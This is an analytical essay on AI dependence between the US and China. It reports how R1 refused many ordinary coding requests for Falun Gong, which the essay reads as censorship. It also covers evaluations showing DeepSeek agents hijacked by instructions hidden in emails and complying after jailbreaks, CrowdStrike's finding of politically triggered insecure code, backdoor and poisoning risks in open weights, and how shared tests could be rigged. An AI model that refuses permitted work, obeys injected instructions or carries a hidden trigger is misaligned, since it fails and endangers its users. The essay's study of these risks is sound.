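CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI tested how easily an attacker could hijack an agent, for example by hiding an instruction in an email that the agent would read. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents using leading American models. In a simulated environment, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied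 with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

These were serious weaknesses but poor evidence of sabotage. Like the flaws in Huawei's code, any attacker could exploit them, and they could easily have come from carelessness. Z.ai, another Chinese company, has since done better. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. The model also held out longer against tailored attacks than other open-weight models did, though not as long as the closed American ones.

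The political slant is deliberate. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models, and Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". But foreigners do not seem to be the main target. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Anyone trying to influence foreign opinion would hardly have neglected English, so the developer was probably trying to satisfy regulators at home.

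CAISI is not neutral, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the DeepSeek results by saying that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Still, CAISI's favourable findings on GLM-5.2 suggest that it does not simply report what Lutnick wants to hear.

By 2026 the evaluators were paying more attention to what attackers could do with Chinese models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. An attacker's victims would face this danger no matter who made the model.

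### Worse code for Tibet

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, reported the result that looks most like a backdoor. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes an experiment on the published weights of R1, which avoided any filters on DeepSeek's servers. The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied the description of the customer, using details that had no bearing on the tasks, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They used 121 descriptions and ran each task five times with each one, which produced 30,250 answers. A second language model scored the answers for security, and it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code on 85 answers that a person had also scored.

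With no description of the customer, 19% of R1's answers had security flaws, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, and the Tibet figure is based on only 250 answers. If the 19% comes from a sample of the same size, one or two gaps this large could appear by chance among 120 comparisons. The broader pattern is more convincing, because mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

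CrowdStrike then asked R1 to build a complete web application for Uyghurs. The application worked, but anyone could open the administrator's page and see the users' data. Every time CrowdStrike repeated the request, the application had severe flaws, while a website R1 built for a football fan club had milder ones.

R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. It would plan the whole program in its reasoning, then answer with a one-line apology. This is a form of censorship, though CrowdStrike calls it an "intrinsic kill switch". Nobody in China can operate it remotely, and the user can see the refusal.

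CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this affected the code it wrote. Other researchers have shown that narrow training can change a model's behavior on unrelated tasks, but CrowdStrike did not test this explanation on R1. The weak effect also counts against sabotage, since nearly three-quarters of the answers for the Tibetan control system were not vulnerable. But a cautious saboteur might want an effect that is easy to deny, and the code is no safer for a Tibetan company if the flaws are unintentional.

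### How much open release protects the recipient

Nobody has publicly documented a deliberate backdoor in a Chinese open-weight model. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, writes that American officials' fear of one has never been "established with any solid evidence". The tests described above could easily have missed a rare trigger, and detectors are unreliable on large language models. But the American government would like companies to stop using these models, so it would have a strong reason to publicize a proven backdoor.

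Open release gives recipients some protection. DeepSeek publishes the same file for everyone, including rival Chinese companies, whereas Crypto AG could sell secure machines to some countries and weak ones to others. The file does not change after download, so test results remain valid, while an update to Huawei equipment can make an earlier inspection out of date. Access to the weights also helps independent researchers trace the source of what they find. Without the weights, CrowdStrike could not have told that the refusals came from R1 itself.

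A supplier could still single out a victim with a trigger that only the victim is likely to use, such as the name of its software. Open-weight developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders have to examine the model without it. A popular model can pass its flaws on to thousands of models built from it.

A recipient can also distill an open model, which means training a new model on its answers. CTGT, an American AI company, distilled a DeepSeek model and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair about China and the other about something similar elsewhere. Albergotti reports that the original denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model acknowledged them. But CrowdStrike found that a smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed even stronger biases than R1. Distillation therefore does not reliably remove a bias.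 CTGT tested only one pair of models, on topics where it knew to expect censorship, so its result is weak evidence that distillation would remove a hidden trigger.

### From device bans to disclosure

Governments reacted first to DeepSeek's app. Within about two weeks of R1's release, Italy's privacy regulator had ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and Australia, Taiwan and Texas had barred the app from government devices. These bans were sensible because officials could otherwise have sent confidential information to a Chinese company. But they did not affect private companies that built products on DeepSeek's weights.

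The American debate turned to those companies in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List the year before. That would have cut off American access to their technology without a government licence. Officials were now considering milder measures, such as limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings.

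Some officials also threatened sanctions on Chinese companies for distilling American models without permission. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) accused Washington of stigmatizing Chinese companies on "groundless pretexts". By mid-October the United States had not put the open-weight developers on the Entity List, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). The next week the Chinese government said it firmly opposed American sanctions on its AI companies.

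In November the Trump administration was considering making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen. Officials hoped disclosure would discourage the use of Chinese models without angering Beijing or American industry. But a notice that a company uses Qwen would not show customers whether their data goes to Alibaba or stays on the company's own machines, and their privacy depends mostly on that.

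Opponents of a ban argue that it would wrongly treat the models as a service rather than a material. Jane Horvath, a lawyer and former chief privacy officer at Apple, called them "raw materials" and told Albergotti, "It's software." A ban would also be hard to enforce, because American companies already have copies that nobody can recall. It is also unclear which models a ban should cover. Albergotti asks what nationality an American model has if it was distilled from a Chinese model that was distilled from an American one.

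The best argument for a ban is that nobody can prove a large model is free of hidden backdoors. This is a good reason to keep Chinese models away from power grids and weapons, where L is enormous, but a weak reason to stop a hotel website from using Qwen to answer questions about refunds. Supporters of a ban also worry about dependence on Chinese models, and the Chinese government gave them more reason to worry in 2026.

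### Beijing considers keeping its best models

Chinese officials discussed over the summer whether to restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including open ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended the meetings, and that any limits might apply only to future models. In May a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system in which developers could release basic tools after a simple filing, more advanced ones would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China or remain unpublished. Later that summer the heads of Chinese laboratories told Asia Society that they were under no government pressure to close their models.

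On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already in the public domain would be exempt and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Companies had to start registering certain transfers immediately, although the public could comment on the draft until 15 November.

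The draft sets three thresholds for large models, according to a social media account linked to Chinese state television and cited in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). The thresholds are more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, more than two trillion weights, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to AKE's *China* (2026). Its published version would be exempt, but a successor of that size would not. Models trained on what the government classes as "core data" could not leave China at all.

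Open releases have not stopped. According to the same account, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration and could release models openly and license them abroad. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became available for download in the days after the announcement.

The draft exempts models that foreigners use through an app, a website or a programming interface. That makes sense for Beijing, since a hosted model stays under Chinese control. But it would allow foreigners the form of access that is riskiest for them, while restricting the weights they could test and run offline.

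A company that has already downloaded Kimi K3 could keep using it whatever Beijing decides, but it would lose future improvements if Beijing ended open releases. That matters in a field where eight months is a significant lag. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* advises users not to assume that every future release will be open. Switching to another open model is usually easier than leaving Nvidia, because all language models take in and produce text. The company would have to repeat its security tests and any extra training, but the harm from dependence, D, is modest as long as somebody else publishes a comparable model. If the best alternatives are also Chinese, one decision in Beijing could remove them all.

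### Declaring shared resources off-limits

Governments could also agree not to poison the models, datasets and software that developers share. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn 2021), a CSET paper, proposes that the United States start international talks about which of these resources should be off-limits to attack. Lohn would begin with data and models for self-driving cars, because sabotaging them would mainly endanger civilians. He argues that an agreement might deter some attacks and would help justify a forceful response to others.

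When Lohn wrote, American organizations dominated production of these resources, and he wanted that to continue. The largest family of open models is now Chinese, so Washington has more to gain from a promise by Beijing. Beijing also has reasons to want a promise from Washington, because Chinese developers use American software such as PyTorch.

If somebody replaced a published model with a doctored copy, users could detect the swap fairly easily because the copy's digital fingerprint would not match the original's. But they would have to check the fingerprint, and Lohn found that machine-learning libraries generally did not do so. Some libraries that did check it used MD5, an outdated method that lets an attacker make a harmless file and a malicious one with the same fingerprint. Lohn proposed that a trusted body keep known-good copies of the most important resources.

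Fingerprints would not help if the developer had poisoned the model before publishing it. The first sign of poisoning might be a series of car crashes. Investigators would have to find the trigger, show that the model had not learned it by accident, and work out who had planted it. Deliberate flaws in shared software are also easy to pass off as mistakes. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, had 34 listed vulnerabilities for 2020.

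Finding a backdoor can depend on luck, as a case from ordinary software shows. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program that many versions of Linux include. A contributor calling himself Jia Tan had spent more than two years winning the trust of the volunteer who maintained the program. Many experts suspected a government, but nobody has publicly proved who was behind the name, so a state that had signed an agreement like Lohn's could have denied involvement.

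Freund reported the backdoor within days. An intelligence agency that found one in a popular model might keep it secret, either to protect its methods or to exploit the backdoor.

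## Suppliers that cut off AI services

A supplier cannot recall weights that a customer has downloaded, but it can end a hosted service at any time. American companies cut off Chinese customers this way in 2024 and 2025. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models from all customers worldwide.

### OpenAI blocks China

OpenAI did not officially offer its services in China, but many Chinese developers built products on its application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another company's model. On 24 June 2024 OpenAI emailed users to say that in 15 days, on 9 July, it would start blocking API traffic from outside its 188 supported countries and regions. The block applied to Hong Kong and Macao as well as mainland China, according to Shi's *US’ OpenAI to Block Access to Its AI Tools in China* (2024).

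OpenAI gave little explanation. A spokeswoman said the company was taking "additional steps" against traffic from regions it did not support (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). The rule was old, but OpenAI had enforced it lightly, mainly against users it caught disguising their location, according to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*. Chinese developers had come to depend on a service whose terms already excluded them, so they had little basis for accusing OpenAI of breaking a promise.

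The block also caused trouble outside China. The Decoder describes a developer whom OpenAI warned about unsupported traffic. This traffic made up about 5% of the developer's total and apparently came from China or Hong Kong, but the developer could not tell which of several projects it came from.

By the day after the email, the Chinese companies Alibaba and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had posted notices urging developers to switch to their models, and Baidu, another Chinese company, was also courting OpenAI's customers. Replacements were therefore available two weeks before the block began, though this does not show how quickly users switched. Some users did not need to switch. Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models through its own cloud, said its service to Chinese customers had not changed. More than a year later, RTÉ reported that some people in China were still reaching ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's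 model, through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. It also said the lack of American services had spurred the growth of Chinese ones.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

Until September 2025, a Chinese company could get round Anthropic's geographical block by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) bars any organization whose ownership puts it under the control of a country such as China, wherever it operates. That includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters there. The announcement mentioned no notice period, and Notebookcheck reported that the new terms took effect the next day.

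Chinese law can compel companies to share data or work with the intelligence services, and Anthropic justified the cutoff by arguing that companies would find such demands hard to resist, whatever their staff wanted. It said they might use Claude to build tools for the Chinese armed forces, or distill it to train competing models. Anthropic was applying to customers the same argument that opponents of Huawei and Kaspersky had made about suppliers.

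The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that the rule might affect companies including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. TRT Afrika's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible effect on Anthropic's revenue in the hundreds of millions. A supplier that gives up that much revenue probably believes its own reasons, but its customers still lose the service. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had their own models, so they could replace Claude more easily than a small Chinese-owned firm abroad that had built its product around it.

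### Eighteen days without Fable

The largest cut-off so far began at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. In response, the company disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Customers got no notice, but they could still use older Claude models.

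Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. It had seen the technique find a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. It complied with the order but said the order did not meet that standard. Nine months earlier, it had warned that Chinese companies could not refuse their government's demands, and foreign customers could now see that the same was true of an American company.

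The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reported. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reserved the right to bring the restrictions back.

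European politicians called this a "kill switch". The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, read the order as part of an American effort to contain China, partly by preventing distillation. The wording lends that reading some support, since a jailbreak works just as well for an American as for a foreigner. But export-control law is about transfers to foreigners, and officials in a hurry may have used the power they had. The order is therefore very strong evidence that Washington could pressure its allies, but weak evidence that it wanted to.

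The practical damage is harder to judge. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Anthropic had launched the model only days before, so few of them can have come to rely on it. A similar order against a model that hospitals had used for three years would do much more harm.

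### Working out how exposed a recipient is

The AI model is only one of the things a customer may lose. A recipient can divide its dependence into layers:

- **Network access.** Every request has to reach the supplier's servers, and the supplier has to accept the account behind it.
- **Updates.** Software on the recipient's own machines needs security repairs, and suppliers retire old models.
- **Cloud.** The recipient may keep its documents and run its other programs in the same company's data centres.
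- **Staff training.** People learn what a particular model does well, which mistakes it makes and how to word a request. When Anthropic agreed that the Indian firm Tata Consultancy Services would give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries, that knowledge became part of what the firm would have to rebuild.
- **Data formats.** To search a large archive by meaning, a model turns each document into a list of numbers. Another model cannot usually read those numbers, so a new supplier has to process the whole archive again.

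For each layer, the recipient needs to estimate how long it would take to get a replacement working and how long it could manage without one. If the replacement would take longer, the difference is how long the recipient would suffer harm.

Suppose, using invented figures, a customs agency uses a foreign model to check declarations and the supplier withdraws everything on day 0. The agency needs 10 days to sign up for another model and 45 to move to another cloud. Training takes 30 days but cannot start until the agency has the new model, so it ends on day 40. Reprocessing the archive takes 60 days and has to wait for the new cloud, so it ends on day 105.

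| Layer | Replacement ready | Agency can manage until | Period of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access to a model | Day 10 | Day 2 | Days 2–10 |
| Cloud | Day 45 | Day 5 | Days 5–45 |
| Staff training | Day 40 | Day 15 | Days 15–40 |
| Data formats | Day 105 | Day 90 | Days 90–105 |
| Updates | Day 60 | Day 120 | None |

The first three periods overlap, so the agency has trouble from day 2 to day 45 and again from day 90 to day 105, a total of 58 days. If a day of trouble costs 0.5 units and the agency puts the chance of such a cut-off at 10%, its expected loss is

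0.10 × 58 × 0.5 = 2.9

which it can use as D, the cost of dependence in the acceptance condition.

If the supplier gave 15 days' notice, as OpenAI did, every replacement would be ready 15 days sooner. The only remaining disruption would last 25 days, from day 5 to day 30, and D would fall to 1.25.

A complete withdrawal is the worst case, but not the only one. The French AI and Digital Council, in *Dependence Day?* (2026), thinks a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary cloud and office services is unlikely, and the June order left Anthropic's other models running. The agency should therefore estimate the probability of a cut-off separately for each layer. It should also doubt its estimates of how long it could manage without the service. Clerks who could check declarations by hand for two days in a quiet month might not keep up for even a morning during a trade dispute, which is when a rival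 would be most tempted to cut off the service.

### Packages from Washington and Beijing

While some American officials were restricting AI services, others were promoting them. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to promote exports of American AI, and the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program that October. The program invites groups of companies to put together a complete package for foreign buyers. The department's diplomats then offer the packages from what officials call a "menu".

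Each package must cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data handling, models, security, and applications for fields such as health care or government. The US Department of Commerce's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) gives favourable treatment to packages in which American content makes up at least 51% of the hardware's value. The models must normally belong to majority American-owned companies. Open-weight models can come from other countries, except China, if an American company supports them. In exceptional cases a foreign company may provide the main hardware or the models, but only for its own country. France's Mistral, for example, could in principle supply the models in a package for France.

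The department received 78 applications and named the first 33 consortia on 16 November 2026. By then it was calling the scheme American SI Exports, for "super intelligence". Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the consortia, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one package, which combines Salesforce's cloud, its data-management software, and AI agents that run on models from Salesforce and other companies. A customs agency that bought the whole package would depend on one country for nearly every row of the table above.

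These designations are of sellers, and a consortium could apply without having a buyer, so the number 33 is not evidence of demand. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to use the programme as a tool of foreign policy instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway.

In its call for proposals, the US government openly states that it wants to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. William Kimmitt, the official in charge, hoped that the world's next AI infrastructure would be "built on American technology, standards, and values". The government offers chosen packages faster export reviews and help with finance, but it does not guarantee an export licence. The department that would issue the licence also ordered the June cut-off, while companies were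 still preparing their applications.

China has made its offers mostly through diplomacy and training. In 2024 it promised to hold ten AI courses and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. Three days after Trump's executive order, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, and said that China would share its experience and products with poorer countries. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. This is an effective pitch to governments that fear an American cut-off, and it helps Beijing influence the rules and win customers for its companies. More than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building at the United Nations in 2024, but the resolution did not commit them to buy anything.

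A country that accepts an AI package from either the United States or China may lose access to the other's. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run DeepSeek's models on Huawei chips. The week before, Washington had warned that using those chips might break American export rules. The Malaysian government distanced itself from the announcement a day later. Beijing has also kept the power to withdraw its technology, as its draft export controls of October 2026 show.

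### What recipients said about control

The European Commission first responded to the Fable shutdown by asking for better treatment. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Euronews, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, said that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*, 2026). Brussels then negotiated with the White House because Anthropic could not restore the service by itself. The EU's cybersecurity agency was among the users who had lost access (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026).

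Others wanted to stop depending on foreign suppliers for access. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that whoever controls another country's infrastructure can shut it off. Indian commentators discussed a public AI fund of $5 billion a year and wider use of open-source models, according to *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026). Yet India had joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for chips and AI, only four months earlier.

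Building an alternative would be slow. Nolan reports that the EU gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside the bloc. Nine days before the shutdown, the Commission had proposed a plan that aims to secure €422 billion of investment over ten years and triple data-centre capacity within five to seven. The Commission had not settled who would pay, and only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, doubted that Europe needed to match the largest American models and suggested smaller, cheaper ones. That is good advice for the customs agency in the example, which only needs a model that can read a declaration.

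### Ways to prepare for a cut-off

Many suppliers will agree to host a service inside the recipient's country, because they can charge for it. Local hosting keeps data under local law and reduces the disruption from a severed cable, but a supplier that still runs the service can cut it off. The French AI and Digital Council says that data centres on French soil might help France in negotiations with Washington but would not stop Washington from switching off American services. The June order depended on the user's nationality, so moving the servers to Paris would have made no difference.

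Having the weights would help more. A supplier that will not hand them over might place them in escrow, where a third party keeps a copy and releases it if the supplier stops the service. The recipient would have to pay for the custodian and for enough chips to run the model, and someone would have to test that each new deposit works. The supplier's government could also forbid the release as an export, so the custodian and the copy would have to be outside its reach. A rival is unlikely to agree to that for its best model. It might agree for one that is a year or two old, especially if comparable open-weight models exist, but if they do, the recipient could download one of those instead.

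A recipient can use two suppliers without anyone's permission, but it has to pay for two contracts and two rounds of security tests, and show its data to two companies. The suppliers need to be in different countries. If each has an independent 5% chance of cutting off the recipient, the chance of losing both is 0.25%, but if both obey the same government, it may be close to 5%. For example, in late June 2026, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the American government's request.

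A second model may also help less than it seems. If the customs agency had one ready and its staff already trained on it, the disruption would shorten only from 58 days to 55, because the agency would still have to move to another cloud. It would do better to also keep a copy of its data and programs in a domestic data centre. If it could switch to that copy within five days, it would avoid all the harm in the example.

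In ordinary times, a supplier could easily promise 90 days' notice before retiring a model or changing its terms. But it could not promise to disobey its government, and a rival government would insist on a national-security exception that would cover the cut-offs the recipient fears most. That government would also worry that customers would spend the 90 days distilling the model. The promise would still be worth having as protection against commercial decisions such as Anthropic's ownership rule.

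The remaining remedy is to rehearse a cutoff by turning the service off for a day and seeing what stops working. The recipient loses some output and angers some staff, and a supplier that hosts the model can see the traffic fall and learn how long the recipient managed without it. But a rehearsal lets the recipient measure its dependence instead of guessing, and tends to reveal dependencies that nobody had listed, such as a payroll program that uses the same account. The recipient can start with an afternoon in one office and work up to a week.

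## Proposals for the United States and China to share AI safety methods

For several years, American experts have suggested that the United States share some of its AI safety methods with China, because an accident with Chinese AI could hurt Americans too. Sharing methods creates less dependence than selling a service, because a supplier cannot cut off a method that the recipient's engineers have learned to apply themselves. American critics mostly worry about what China would gain, but Chinese officials would also have to consider what the Americans might have hidden in the methods.

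### From failsafes to shared tests

Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania made an early proposal of this kind for CSET. They asked readers to imagine a nuclear-armed underwater drone straying into another state's waters, and noted that Russia planned to field such a drone. They suggested that American, Chinese and Russian experts work on failsafe mechanisms, which stop a system or return it to a safe state when something goes wrong, and on supervisory algorithms, which monitor other programs for signs of trouble. Their precedent was the Cold War offer of permissive action links (PALs).

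Imbrie and Kania proposed that experts from the three countries first agree on definitions, then review published research together and perhaps work on standards for testing self-driving vehicles. If those steps went well, each government would then say which kinds of research it was willing to share. They admitted that the exchange might be one-sided or that a participant might exploit it, and thought that a few early meetings would show whether the idea could work.

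A failsafe for a weapon should worry a recipient more than most other safety technology, because its purpose is to stop the weapon. Suppose a drone returns to base whenever it loses contact with its commander. An enemy that knows this can send the drone home by jamming its radio. If a recipient copies the supplier's design exactly, the supplier will know how to disable the recipient's drones, even though the failsafe contains no backdoor. The recipient would do better to adopt the general idea and keep its own version secret.

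The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created, also used PALs as a model for helping rivals make military AI safer. The workshop that OpenAI and Berkeley reported on in 2023 dealt more with civilian models. Its participants listed hotlines, incident reports and joint attempts to break models, and proposed sharing datasets and evaluations, which test what a model can do and whether it behaves safely.

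The risk from a shared dataset depends on how the recipient uses it. For example, a laboratory risks little if it only tests its finished models on a shared collection of requests that a model should refuse. If it trains on the collection, the supplier can influence the model's weights, and Souly and colleagues showed that a small number of poisoned documents is enough to plant a backdoor.

### What the supplier might give away

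Karson Elmgren, who wrote the RAND commentary on engaging with China, thinks the main danger is to the United States, because many safety methods also make models more capable or can be turned to other purposes. Training on human ratings teaches a model whatever values the raters reward, so it can serve the Chinese Communist Party as well as it serves Americans. A test of whether a model can help with hacking can also be used to train it to hack. Research into how models work internally, which aims to show whether they are safe, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Those designs are most useful to developers who are short of chips, as Chinese companies are under the export controls.

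Better safety methods could encourage riskier uses of AI. Elmgren compares them to seat belts and brakes, which may encourage a driver to go faster. If American methods made Chinese AI somewhat more reliable, the Chinese armed forces might put it into weapons sooner, when it could still fail badly enough to start a crisis. Elmgren says American policymakers had a similar worry about giving PALs to Pakistan, although the officials the New York Times reporters quoted gave other reasons.

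Elmgren therefore prefers to exchange ideas about managing AI. The two countries could compare frameworks for handling risk, discuss which model abilities should count as red lines, or describe how they set up institutes to test models. The United States might learn more than it taught on some of these subjects. When Elmgren wrote in January 2025, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still debating how incident reporting should work.

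The usual reply is that China's excellent researchers will eventually find the same methods even if no one shares them. Elmgren accepts much of this but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up.

The reply also weakens the case for sharing. If Chinese researchers would find a method within six months, sharing it gives up only six months of American advantage, but Chinese AI is also safer for only that long. The methods most worth sharing are those that do little for a model's performance, because Chinese companies would be slow to develop them and the United States would give up the least advantage by sharing them. But a company with no commercial reason to invent a safeguard may also have none to use it, so the Chinese government might have to require it.

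Elmgren also wants experts from the two countries to meet now, so that they know each other if their governments later need to cooperate. Ding makes a similar argument about PALs. University researchers already have such ties, since Americans and Chinese write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety. But the laboratories' experience in the 1990s suggests that officials can quickly break such ties.

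### Four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish four risks of technical cooperation. A project could advance dangerous AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets about other technology, or give a rival the opportunity to do harm. They assess four areas of research for these risks.

| Area | Where a rival could plant a backdoor | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to check a claim about a model, a chip or a data centre | In the checking tool, so that a state that cheats appears to comply | Details of chips, and of a data centre's security |
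| Protocols: agreed procedures and standards | Almost nowhere, though a state may push for standards that suit it | Little, unless the procedure concerns national security |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and research software | In code or machines that both sides use | Details of the national systems it is built on |
| Evaluations: tests of a model's abilities and safety | In the testing system, or in the model while outsiders have access to it | Ways to draw out dangerous abilities, and secrets about cyber or other weapons |

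They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on. A verification tool checks a claim that a state has already made, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. Learning that the claim is true doesn't teach anyone to build a better model. The two sides can also agree in advance on exactly what the tool will reveal, and some proposed devices would work without access to the design of the chips they monitor. If both sides help develop the tool, both have more reason to trust its results.

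One exception is the branch of verification that tries to prove mathematically that a model will behave as its designers specified, because the attempt could uncover abilities they did not know about. Existing methods of this kind are far from working on large language models.

Protocols are safe to share mainly because they contain knowledge that everyone already has. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident, which incidents are serious enough to report, and who should be told what. Governments could also set standards for protecting a model's weights from theft without revealing how any company protects its own. As a precedent, the researchers cite the International Organization for Standardization, through which countries agree on rules for cryptography before building their own secure systems.

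The same organization also adopted Dual EC, which makes that precedent less reassuring than it looks. A backdoor can be hidden in a protocol that specifies a particular algorithm with particular constants, but not in one that requires people to report an incident within three days. Bucknall and colleagues say that agreeing on protocols gives a rival no way to do direct harm, but this is true only of protocols of the second kind.

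Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has so many uses. Computers that run safety experiments can also train a harmful model. But Bucknall and colleagues see one advantage in a shared computing centre, since each side could more easily notice if the other were using it to get ahead.

Evaluations are the hardest methods to decide whether to share, because the most useful ones are the most sensitive. Testers checking whether a model could help with a cyberattack try to get its best possible performance, and their techniques may improve the model for everyone. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it better at many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A weapons programme could also use a good test to measure its progress. Rivals could reduce these risks by writing test questions together instead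 of giving each other access to their models, and by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased answers.

A rival that supplies safety tests could also leave out a test for the one failure it hoped to exploit, and the recipient would then trust a model that had passed every test. Reading the test code would not reveal the omission, because every test in it would be genuine. The recipient can address this fairly easily by adding its own tests and treating the supplier's as a supplement.

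Bucknall and colleagues deliberately leave out the benefits of cooperation, so their ranking shows where pL and D in the acceptance condition are likely to be small, but not where B is large. For protocols, pL and D are small, but B may be small too. For verification, L could be very large even if p is small, because a state that relied on a rigged tool might keep its side of a treaty for years while its rival secretly broke it.

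### Building a verification tool together

Hardware for checking how states use their AI chips is still at an early stage, but arms-control inspectors have faced the same problem in checking warheads. From 2007 Britain and Norway worked together on a device called an information barrier. It measures the radiation from a closed container and shows the inspectors only a green or a red light, so they can check what the owner has declared without learning how the weapon works.

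Two rivals might do something similar for AI. In a hypothetical agreement, neither may use more than 10,000 chips in a single training run. Chips that train one model together constantly exchange results, so a monitor on the cables between them could detect a run above the limit. It would show a green light for compliance and a red one for a violation. The host would fear that the monitor will copy its model or map its network, and the inspecting state would fear that the host has rigged the monitor to stay green.

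Engineers from both countries would first design the device around an old, simple processor that each side can examine completely, and leave out any radio or permanent memory. They would publish the plans and the software, and pay outsiders who find flaws. Each government would compile the software itself and check that it gets the same result, which is far easier for a few thousand lines of code than it was for Huawei's products.

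Neither country can then make the monitors alone, because the other would not trust them. Each side buys ordinary components on the open market from sellers the other has picked at short notice. Engineers from both sides assemble 40 monitors together in a third country.

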